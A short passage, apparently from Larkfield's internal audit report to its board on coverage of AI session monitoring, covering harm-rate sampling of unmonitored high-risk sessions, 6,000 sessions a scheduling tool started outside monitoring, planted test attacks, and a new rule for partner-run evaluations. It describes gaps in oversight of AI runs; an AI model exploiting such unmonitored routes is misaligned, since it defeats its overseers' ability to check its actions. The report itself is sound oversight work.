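Staff read 1,500 uncovered high-risk sessions and 1,500 from the other groups, and found no serious harm. The rate of serious harm is therefore plausibly no more than about 0.2% in either set of sessions sampled, or up to seven harmful sessions among the 3,400 high-risk ones with logs and up to 90 among the other 45,000. Staff could not read the 1,400 sessions whose logs a partner holds.

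In August an engineer found 6,000 unmonitored sessions that a scheduling tool had started, and was rewarded for it. The log now includes them under custom research setups. Under the previous list of surfaces, overall coverage would have been 95.6%.

Internal audit prepared the report and sent it to the board. Two monitoring engineers suggested attacks but did not choose which ones to plant. From 1 January, Larkfield will stop any partner-run evaluation whose logs it can't read in real time.
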